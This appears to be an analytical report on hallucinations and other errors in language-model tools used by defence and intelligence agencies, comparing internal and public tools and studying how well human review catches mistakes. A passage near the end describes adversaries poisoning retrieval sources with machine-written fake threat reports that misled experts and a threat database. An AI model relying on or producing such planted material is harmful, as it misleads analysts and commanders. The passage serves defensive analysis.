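Rarity does not explain everything, though. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version published in *Nature* in 2026, points out that models have often invented references, even though books and articles are usually mentioned many times. It suggests that neural networks may store titles less reliably than databases do. If that is right, an agency shouldn't assume that a model will cite a well-known report correctly, but it can use ordinary software to check every citation against its own files.

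Training text also contains falsehoods, which a model may reproduce accurately. By the definitions above, a conspiracy theory copied from the training text is an ordinary error, because the model had a source for it. Teaching a finished model new facts does not reliably cure hallucination either. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them. The Pentagon's idea of training models on classified data could run into the same problem.

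Some researchers think hallucination is inevitable. Cossio sets out a proof that, for any language model a computer can run, someone can construct a set of questions and correct answers on which the model will sometimes fail. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program that looks up answers in a fixed set, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", would never hallucinate. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof allows only one correct output for each question. It can therefore count "I don't know" as a failure, even though that is often the best answer available in intelligence work.

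### How scoring rewards a guess

The second stage of training makes the model more useful and removes many invented answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that some survive because developers compete on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess might earn a point but a blank cannot. Kalai's team examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

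Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of naming the right fuel depot. Under exam scoring, a guess is worth 0.6 points on average and "I don't know" is worth zero. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were 1 percent.

The team's remedy is to announce a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 percent, the deduction is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) The 60 percent guess now has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, so the model scores higher by abstaining. At 80 percent, the expected score would be 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or +0.2, so the model should answer.

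Results for two older OpenAI models show how much the choice of rule matters. On 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and left the rest unanswered. The figures for o4-mini were 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. Their scores per 100 questions would be as follows.

| Cost of a wrong answer | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
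| 0 points | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 1 point | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| 3 points | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |

A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank o4-mini first, although it was wrong more than three times as often as the other model. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, both models score lower than a program that never answers.

The team then instructed GPT-5-mini to always make its best guess. Its wrong answers rose to 76.7 percent, its right answers rose only to 21.8 percent, and it answered almost every question. The weights were the same, so instructions alone can greatly change how often a model guesses. This doesn't prove that leaderboards originally caused models to guess.

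The operators of an internal tool could counter the incentive to guess by writing standing instructions that reward admitting ignorance, but the benefit may be limited. The team told four leading models of the time that declining to answer would earn 75 or 90 percent of the credit for a right answer, which is equivalent to deducting 3 or 9 points for an error. All four still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by never answering. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing.

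### A wrong date and a report that does not exist

The summary on unit X could be wrong in two ways. The model could copy a mistake from a real report that gives the date of a fuel delivery as 12 May instead of 21 May. It could also cite a report that nobody wrote, with a plausible serial number. Either fault could mislead the general about when the brigade will move.

The non-existent report ought to be easier to catch. A reader who searches for the serial number finds nothing, whereas one who opens the real report sees "12 May" and is reassured. It would take a second source, such as a satellite image of the fuel trucks, to expose the wrong date. (If the model had miscopied a correct date, opening the report would be enough.)

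On a secret network, however, staff can see only what their clearance and task allow, so an analyst who can't find the report may assume that it exists somewhere she can't access. To find out, she needs a colleague with wider access, or software that can confirm whether a serial number is real without revealing the report's contents. An invented source may therefore go undetected for longer in an internal tool than in a public one.

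The two faults differ most in provenance, the path from a claim back to its source. The wrong date can be traced to a report, so once somebody notices the mistake, officials can correct that report, find the papers that cited it and warn their readers. The invented report has no author to question about the source's reliability and no original to withdraw.

In the West Midlands police case, for example, anyone with a fixture list could prove that the football match in the report was invented, since West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day. Working out where the claim had come from took much longer. The chief constable first blamed "one individual doing one Google search", according to Inside World Football's *West Midlands Police apologises for Aston Villa-Maccabi Tel Aviv debacle*. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that he later conceded, in a letter to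 MPs, that the claim came from Copilot. Microsoft couldn't reproduce the result, according to Gizmodo's *British police used Microsoft Copilot for faulty report that led to ban*. That doesn't rule out Copilot as the source, because the same question can produce a different answer on another day, so without a saved copy of the conversation, investigators have to rely on what people remember.

### When one invention looks like two sources

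NIST warns that when many organisations rely on one model, their failures can become correlated. For example, every analyst whose tool retrieves the report with the wrong date will get 12 May, so this ordinary error probably spreads more reliably than a hallucination does. But each copy cites the same report, so a careful reader can see that five papers rely on one source.

Invented details are more likely to change when a question is repeated, as Kalai's three birthdays show. A user can therefore ask twice and discard answers that disagree. In the experiments reported in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, this check reduced wrong answers in all four models but also discarded some right ones. It does not catch the copied date, which will be the same both times.

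The same instability can mislead people who don't compare notes. Suppose analysts in two agencies put similar questions about unit X to the same model. It invents an intercept for one and a human source's account for the other, and both suggest that the unit will move early. The general sees two agencies reach the same conclusion from different kinds of source, which looks like independent confirmation.

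Suppose the general initially thinks the brigade is as likely to move as not, and a genuine report of this kind is four times as likely to appear if the brigade is about to move as if it isn't. One such report should raise the probability of a move to 80 percent, and a second, independent one should raise it to about 94 percent. If both reports are inventions with no basis in events, the probability should have stayed at 50 percent.

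A hallucinated claim can also acquire a real source. If an analyst includes the claim in a paper that goes into the agency's database, another analyst's tool may retrieve that paper and cite it correctly. A reader who checks only that citation will think the claim is supported.

### How people get things wrong

Analysts misread documents, favour evidence that fits what they expect, and believe sources who lie. Besides the invented match, Cooke found several such faults in the West Midlands report. Dutch commanders told his inspectors that the figure of 5,000 officers came up in their briefing as the number deployed in Paris for an Israeli national team match. If so, someone attributed a real figure to the wrong city. The report accused Maccabi fans of throwing "innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police instead said that an apparently pro-Palestinian group threw one Maccabi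 fan into a canal. A single report of an assault on a taxi driver became "serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers".

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias about the fans had influenced the force's assessments. These distortions probably mattered more than the football match, because they bore directly on how dangerous the visitors would be. They also look like human mistakes, since each has a real event behind it. But some of the Amsterdam claims may have come from Copilot too, and without the officer's discarded notes nobody can say with confidence whether Copilot or a person made each error.

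Human sources also invent information, and other unreliable sources can seem to confirm it. In 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. His main source, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, later admitted that he had made up the story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of Powell's supporting sources a fabricator. Investigators could trace these claims to particular people, examine their motives and establish who had ignored the warnings. When a model invents an intercept, there is no comparable motive for investigators to examine.

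People don't always leave a better trail, though. A tool that links each sentence to a passage and keeps a log could make the work on unit X easier to reconstruct than an unrecorded video call. That advantage depends on the links leading to real documents that support each sentence.

### Does the general need to know the difference?

A decision-maker might reasonably consider this distinction irrelevant. If a false warning about unit X draws troops away from another border, the harm is the same whether a model invented the warning, a clerk mistyped it or a defector lied.

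*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* supports this view, noting that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the safe load of a lift. An ordinary error can also be much worse than a hallucination. If the summary drops the word "not" from a genuine intercept about an attack, people may die, whereas citing a non-existent newspaper article about the brigade's football team would do little harm.

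The general's view is therefore right at the moment of decision, and anyone who scores a tool should give more weight to the mistakes that would do more harm. But the analyst has to decide what to put in the briefing before anyone knows which sentences are false. She can check whether the reports cited in the summary exist and support its claims, even though she can't yet compare the summary with unit X's future movements.

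Hallucinations and ordinary errors also need different fixes. If a real report had the wrong date, the agency needs to correct that report, because a better model would still repeat the mistake. If the model invented the report, the agency has to change the model, its instructions or the software that checks its citations.

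## Are internal tools more accurate than public ones?

Nobody outside government knows whether internal tools are more accurate, because no agency or maker has published a test comparing an internal tool with its public version on the same questions. Officials have made claims, users have given opinions, and researchers have measured comparable products in law, journalism and open-source research. Those studies suggest that an internal tool has a clear advantage when the answer is in documents the public version can't reach, and little or none otherwise.

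### What officials and users say

When GenAI.mil opened with Gemini in December 2025, the War Department (2025) said that using retrieval and Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", but it gave no figures and did not say what it was comparing the tool with. The claim is probably true if the comparison is with the same model without search or retrieval. But the public version of Gemini can also search Google, so the announcement is not evidence that the internal tool is more accurate than the public one.

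The War Department's tool reminds users to double-check everything it provides, according to a department article. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* noted that, as of June 2026, the department had not disclosed any error rates or internal assessment of the answers. Defense One reported "months of security testing" before ChatGPT Mil joined the site, but security tests don't check whether answers are true. Officials may have better evidence than they have released, since the department evaluated Claude's answers before deploying it.

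In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), one defence official said that the tool seemed to draw on Google's saved web pages unless users turned that setting off, and called this "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". Nobody had trained users to look for the setting. The official thought older military chatbots worked well by relying on documents that a unit or group had chosen for its own work.

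The preference for chosen documents is sensible, but nobody had measured the problem, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for it. The official would rather have the model rely on what it learned in training than on uncontrolled sources. Yet much of that training material also comes from the web, and the model reproduces it without a citation. Google reportedly marks text taken from the saved pages, so a careful user can at least see where it came from. A Google representative sent the reporters a document about how the company curates its index but did not answer their specific questions.

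Users also disagreed about whether the tool improved on its predecessors. A senior Army official called Gemini "one of the better, if not the best" models the military had given him, and said its answers read more like natural language than those of some other models. A defence official said people were "furious" about losing the more capable NIPRGPT. A reservist who used the tool for 60-day training plans thought the results were fine, but they left out doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop".

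They spoke little more than a week after the launch, and none had counted errors. Most judged style and features, which are a poor guide to accuracy because a model can be fluent and wrong. The reservist's complaint about terminology is more useful because a set of military manuals might fix that problem.

### What should change inside the network

Because the weights are the same, an internal tool without access to the agency's documents should make the same kinds of mistakes as the public version. Access to those documents makes the biggest difference. If this morning's intercept answers a general's question, only the internal tool can read it. This advantage disappears when the question is about something public. ChatGPT searches the web by default, and its users can upload their own files. An analyst who wants to know what a foreign minister said at noon might do better with the public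 version than with a tool on a disconnected network, which has no live search and may run an older model.

Fine-tuning might also help, but Claude Gov, the best-documented model built for this work, has no public accuracy scores. The general evidence is encouraging for narrow tasks. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that models adapted to a field consistently beat general ones at tasks within it. In one study, seven general chatbots scored 25 percent below specialised models at picking out names and technical terms from tweets about cyber threats.

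However, these experiments don't show that a fine-tuned model would invent fewer claims about unit X, because picking out names is very different from writing an assessment, and many of the models tested are now very old.

### The closest parallel is legal research

Lawyers also work from large collections of documents, have to cite them, and get into serious trouble for invented citations. Several companies sell them tools that connect a language model to a legal database, much as an agency connects one to its own reporting. These companies have made similar promises. In February 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

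In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) checked such claims. In spring 2024 they put more than 200 questions to three products from Thomson Reuters and its competitor LexisNexis, and to GPT-4 without a legal database. They graded the answers by hand and counted one as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support it, so their figures include some ordinary errors. The products hallucinated on between 17 and 33 percent of the questions, less often than GPT-4.

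The comparison may also overstate the benefit of retrieval, because the team told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" in order to get definite answers with citations. Kalai's experiment with GPT-5-mini showed that a model can give many more wrong answers when its instructions push it to guess.

Using a small set of carefully chosen documents did not solve the problem either. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, drew only on articles by the company's own lawyers. It did not fully answer 62 percent of the questions, and the answers it did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The defence official who wanted hand-picked documents should expect a tool that often fails to answer fully, and should still check the answers it gives.

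These results may be out of date, because LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. A later test, from July 2025, makes a better comparison. The testing company Vals AI put 200 questions about American law to three specialised legal tools and to ChatGPT, which could search the web. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The results, published in Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), were nearly equal. The legal tools were 78 to 81 percent accurate on the questions they answered, and ChatGPT was 80 percent.

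The legal tools scored 6 points higher, on average, for the quality of their sources. ChatGPT did better on sources only where a question needed the latest information, because the specialised products often draw only on their own databases. If an internal tool works the same way, its answers may be no more accurate than ChatGPT's on public matters, but an analyst will find them easier to check, which improves accountability.

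This result has two limitations. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing, and Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, which could remove the worst performers. More importantly, most American law is public, so ChatGPT could find much of it on the web, whereas it could not find a secret report about unit X. The near-tie is therefore some evidence about open-source analysis but very little about classified work.

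When ChatGPT couldn't find a particular judgment or law, its response often acknowledged this and then gave an answer from its training data anyway. The graders sometimes gave these responses partial credit, but a general in a hurry might remember the answer without the caveat.

### The search program matters as much as the model

Agencies usually announce which model they have bought but rarely say which program searches the documents. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) shows why the search program matters. It analyses answers to 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. The answers came from four models, each used with two search programs, one that matches keywords and one that looks for passages with a similar meaning. The table gives the share of answers with at least one claim that the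 evidence contradicted or didn't support.

| Model and search program | Data protection law | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, keywords | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5, similar meaning | 36.2% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4, keywords | 30.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4, similar meaning | 20.1% | 9.5% |

GPT-5 is newer and stronger than GPT-4, but it beat GPT-4 only with keyword search and did considerably worse with the other search program. An agency that replaces Claude with ChatGPT but keeps its old search program could therefore lose accuracy even if ChatGPT is the better model. The weakest model in the study, a small open-weight version of Llama, had unsupported claims in up to 48 percent of its answers. Governments that choose a small open model because it is easy to run on their own machines risk similar errors, although larger and newer open models are much stronger.

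Even when few claims are unsupported, many answers can contain one. On data protection law, GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5 percent of those claims lacked support, but they appeared in a fifth of the answers. A summary of unit X's week might also contain 18 claims, and the reader could not tell from the wording which one to doubt.

Questions with a mistaken assumption may be even riskier. Das and colleagues found hallucinations particularly common in answers to them, whereas Magesh's team found that legal tools did better on them than on other questions. Das and colleagues' main data set has only 13 such questions, so the disagreement may not mean much. But analysts do ask them. For example, "Why has unit X left its depot?" may prompt a model to explain the move even if the unit is still there.

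### How a model gets good sources wrong

Retrieval gives the model a document, but the model must still identify what kind of document it is. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes presented one side's argument as the court's decision, or gave the opposite of what the court had decided. In one answer, it described Nebraska's supreme court as having reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible. LexisNexis's tool relied on an overturned decision and cited the case that overturned it as support.

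Intelligence files pose the same problems. A model can present a human source's claim as the agency's judgment. An agency may also withdraw a report after discovering that its source lied, but the original text will still match the analyst's question. Unless the search program excludes or flags withdrawn reports, the model may cite it.

News matches the speed of intelligence work more closely. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of 2,709 answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31 percent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 percent. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, while the other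 assistants were all below 25 percent.

The assistants did worst on stories that were changing quickly or had complicated timelines. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 46 percent of answers about why the United States had bombed Yemen, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The general's question about unit X is more like the Yemen question than the World Cup one.

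Those percentages should not be applied directly to GenAI.mil. The researchers tested free products that are now well over a year old. They also asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which gave it another chance to cite badly. The graders worked for broadcasters that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, so they may have been strict. The products were also improving. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in the previous round to 37 percent in this one.

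The kinds of mistake are likely to last longer than the percentages. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the study, collects examples:

- Copilot gave NATO 30 members and left out Sweden. It had accurately cited a news story from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024.
- ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death, although the source it cited identified his successor.
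- Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not done so.

In intelligence work, the most dangerous of these mistakes would be treating a missing report as evidence that nothing happened. An agency may have no report of a brigade moving because the brigade stayed where it was, or because clouds hid it from the satellite. The missing report doesn't show which is true, so a model would be wrong to tell a general on that basis that the brigade hasn't moved.

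Adversaries can also put false documents where an agency will collect them. Palmieri and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2, a primitive model by today's standards, to write fake reports about cyber threats. Ten professional threat hunters accepted the fakes as genuine about as often as they did real reports. When the researchers fed fakes into a database of cyber threats, it returned false information about who was behind attacks. Retrieval would make this worse, because the model would quote the fake accurately and cite it, making the error look well sourced.

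### Measurements from intelligence work

Of the studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed, more than 20 named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated. That system connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to a purpose-built collection of documents. It had a hallucination rate of 4 percent and a factual accuracy of 92 percent. If both figures cover the same claims, about half of its mistakes were not hallucinations.

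Four percent is much better than most of the legal results, but the conditions were favourable because the researcher built the document collection for the test. The researcher also kept the test data private, so nobody else can repeat the test, and the system failed to complete 11 percent of its tasks. Palmieri and colleagues regard 4 percent as the lowest rate to expect from a system of this kind. That seems right for the same model working on messier files, though a newer model might do better. Palmieri and colleagues chose the studies by hand, so they may have missed some, and they could not include tests that agencies keep secret.

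In cyber security, a model's results depend heavily on the task. On one set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 91 percent and human experts averaged 72 percent. In another study, researchers followed the actual work of threat analysts, who sort through incoming reports, search for context and write up what they find. None of the models tested met the analysts' standards for describing a complex attacker or for the quality of the report. Later models have probably narrowed that gap, but a supplier could have misled an intelligence agency about what it was buying even by quoting the multiple-choice result accurately.

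### When the search finds nothing

When an internal tool's documents don't contain the answer, it relies on the model's memory. *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, provides current scores for that kind of knowledge. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models answer without documents or search tools and are told to abstain unless they are confident.

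The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. When the test launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The leading models have improved a lot since then, as Artificial Analysis showed in March 2026 and again in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which covers models available at the start of November. The table converts some published scores into answers per 100 questions.

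| Model | Test and date | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original, November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Original, March 2026 | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Original, March 2026 | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Revised, November 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised, November 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 |

The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding. The revised test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the newest models have improved by more than the table shows.

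Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers as Claude. If a wrong answer loses three points, Claude scores 2 and Gemini scores 45. An agency that cares more about false warnings than about gaps would prefer Gemini on this evidence. Claude might be the better choice for brainstorming, where an analyst will check every idea.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. It measures how often the model answers wrongly when it should abstain. The lowest rate in November was 4 percent, for Gemini 4 Argon. This figure is not comparable to the 4 percent in the open-source intelligence study, which applies to finished work based on documents.

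None of the questions involve secret reporting, and each has one short answer, so the test is weak evidence of whether a model can judge an army's intentions. It is still relevant to tools with retrieval because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model needs some knowledge of its own to search well, for instance to recognise an acronym. If the reports refer to unit X's fuel depot by an abbreviation that the model doesn't recognise, it may search for the wrong words and miss all of those reports.

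The two Gemini models from March also show how a delayed update can leave users with a less reliable model. The newer one gave about as many correct answers as the older one but little more than half as many wrong ones, because it abstained more often. If staff on GenAI.mil were still using Gemini 3 Pro during their eight-week wait for its successor, their version probably gave more wrong answers than the public one when answering from memory.

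## Does human review catch what the model gets wrong?

The Pentagon relies on its staff to catch the model's errors. When GenAI.mil opened, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told them to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", according to *Pentagon Deploys Google's Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* (Alleyne, 2025). He also wrote in an email that "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day", as quoted in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025). The instruction to verify makes users responsible for mistakes, but it doesn't give them more time or better access to sources.

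Nobody has published evidence that human review catches the model's errors in intelligence analysis. Palmieri and colleagues call human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in open-source intelligence. The only directly relevant result they found was that threat hunters failed to spot fake reports. One research team designed careful checkpoints for reviewing an AI agent's work but didn't test whether analysts catch errors there. The best evidence on checking a model's text therefore comes from studies of doctors and lawyers, and the best military evidence comes from a task with pictures of aircraft.

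### Why people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when an analyst puts an invented intercept about unit X into her briefing. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it, such as a report of cancelled leave that the summary left out. *For the record*, a review of machine-written medical notes, says omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

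People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it came from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

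Language models may make automation bias worse because they write so well. Pfaff warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that analysts may give too much weight to assessments that sound authoritative. That is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that tested this directly.

There is better evidence that reliability makes people careless. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) raises the same worry about medical models. An agency should expect its staff to check a good model less, though that isn't a reason to choose a worse one.

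### How long checking takes

In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used software to help them check claims in data-driven articles. They averaged 6.0 verdicts in 24.3 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict. At that pace, a summary with 20 claims would take 80 minutes to check. An analyst who could have written the summary herself in 90 minutes would save only 10. But looking up a serial number takes much less than four minutes, and asking another agency about a source may take days.

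In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each need a one-page brief with figures from company filings, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. Both ask a model for a draft. One checks it, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, leaves it unchecked and finishes in six. The second analyst saves more time but leaves the two wrong figures for somebody else to deal with.

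Lijo proposes a way to weigh time saved against extra errors. Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks. Over those hundred tasks it saves 1,800 minutes, so it is worth using only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to put right. A mistake on a travel form would easily pass this test, but a false warning that sends troops to the wrong border would not.

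Even a perfect model saves limited time if somebody reads everything it produces. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, used tasks that took experts seven hours on average. Graders needed over an hour for each comparison of finished work. Lijo points out that the paper's estimate for GPT-5 was a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews the work and redoes what fails. OpenAI had announced that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Review time alone would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times. Newer models need fewer repairs, but they raise that limit only if their work is also quicker to check.

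A busy reviewer might check only a few of a summary's claims. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka, 2026) shows why checking a few claims reveals little about the whole document, especially when errors are rare. If one of 20 claims is false and she checks five at random, she has a 25 percent chance of finding it. If the summary had 20 more claims, all true, her chance would fall to 12.5 percent, so the longer summary is more likely to pass with the same error. She would do better to check the claims on which the judgment depends.

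### Members of the public and West Point cadets

The largest national security experiment on this subject, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly. In most rounds, they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers described the source of the advice as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

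Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern is consistent with that, but switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these percentages measure willingness to follow advice rather than automation bias.

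Participants who did well in practice rounds were less likely to change their answers on AI advice. Those with perfect scores switched 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. Those figures understate the risk because about half of the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

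The cadets also switched more often when told the adviser was thoroughly tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when told it was still in testing (4.6 percent), while the public barely distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is encouraging because an agency can tell analysts how well tested a model is.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust. Cadets were counted as rejecting correct advice 229 times in 516 rounds, although the advice can have been correct in only about half of the 516. Many of them had presumably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

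West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment can't show that it does. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but not for the three years between the two surveys, during which ChatGPT appeared. The experiment's task, judging an aircraft's tail, is also very different from checking a page of prose.

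### Doctors and lawyers

The experiment most like an analyst's review of a draft had 20 primary care doctors edit AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises this 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Four of the replies contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty replies, and only one doctor corrected all four. Ninety percent of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. The study was small, and the doctors may have taken less care than usual because no real patient was waiting, but they were experts working in their own field.

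Another group did worse when the model was wrong, despite being trained. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 percent did so, NEJM Clinician reports. Half the doctors received recommendations with planted errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. No group worked without AI, so some of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than from believing bad advice. The study also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

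*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists in which experience reduced the problem. They read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. An agency that gives its newest analysts the most AI drafts to check would be relying on the people most likely to miss the errors.

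The most relevant study for tools with retrieval is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 46 doctors, nearly all dermatologists, answered questions and then saw a model's answer with its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the model's answer and could change their own answers.

Doctors were more likely to accept the model's answer if they thought a source supported it, whether the answer was right or wrong. When the model was right, doctors who had been wrong adopted its answer 76.9 percent of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34 percent if they didn't. When the model was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The last two samples are small, and the errors that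 seemed supported may have come from harder questions. Still, an analyst who opens a cited report about unit X and sees a roughly relevant paragraph could easily accept a wrong answer for the same reason.

Human review can work well. *For the record* cites a study in which it cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A reviewer who has the recording, or was in the room, can compare the note with what people said. An analyst checking a summary of 50 reports she hasn't read is much less likely to catch errors.

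High stakes don't guarantee that people check, either. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number grew each year even though judges had punished lawyers for them. Because this is a count rather than a rate, it doesn't show how often lawyers catch fabricated citations.

### An illustration with 100 summaries

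Suppose an agency's tool writes 100 summaries a day with 20 claims each, and the model fabricates 2 percent of those claims. These numbers are invented, but they would mean 40 fabrications among 2,000 claims each day. If the fabrications fall at random, about 33 of the summaries contain at least one. The table shows what the reviewers miss.

| Share of fabrications caught | Fabricated claims let through | Summaries still containing one |
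|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 33 |
| One third | 27 | 24 |
| 50% | 20 | 18 |
| 70% | 12 | 11 |
| 90% | 4 | 4 |

The doctors who edited patient messages would be in the second row. At four minutes per claim, checking everything would take 133 hours, or a full day's work for about 17 people. If the agency assigns four people, they can check fewer than a quarter of the claims in a day. Even if they made no mistakes, they would miss most of the fabrications unless they knew which claims were likely to be fabricated.

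A better model would reduce the 40, but reviewers would probably also check less. Lijo calculates how long a reviewer who knows how often drafts contain an error should keep checking. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes and missing it wastes c minutes later, checking is worthwhile until the chance that an error remains falls to κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, that is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. The reviewer stops at that point whether one draft in ten or one in fifty was faulty at the start. So a better model saves time, but it doesn't reduce the errors that reach the reader until its error rate falls below 0.85 percent.

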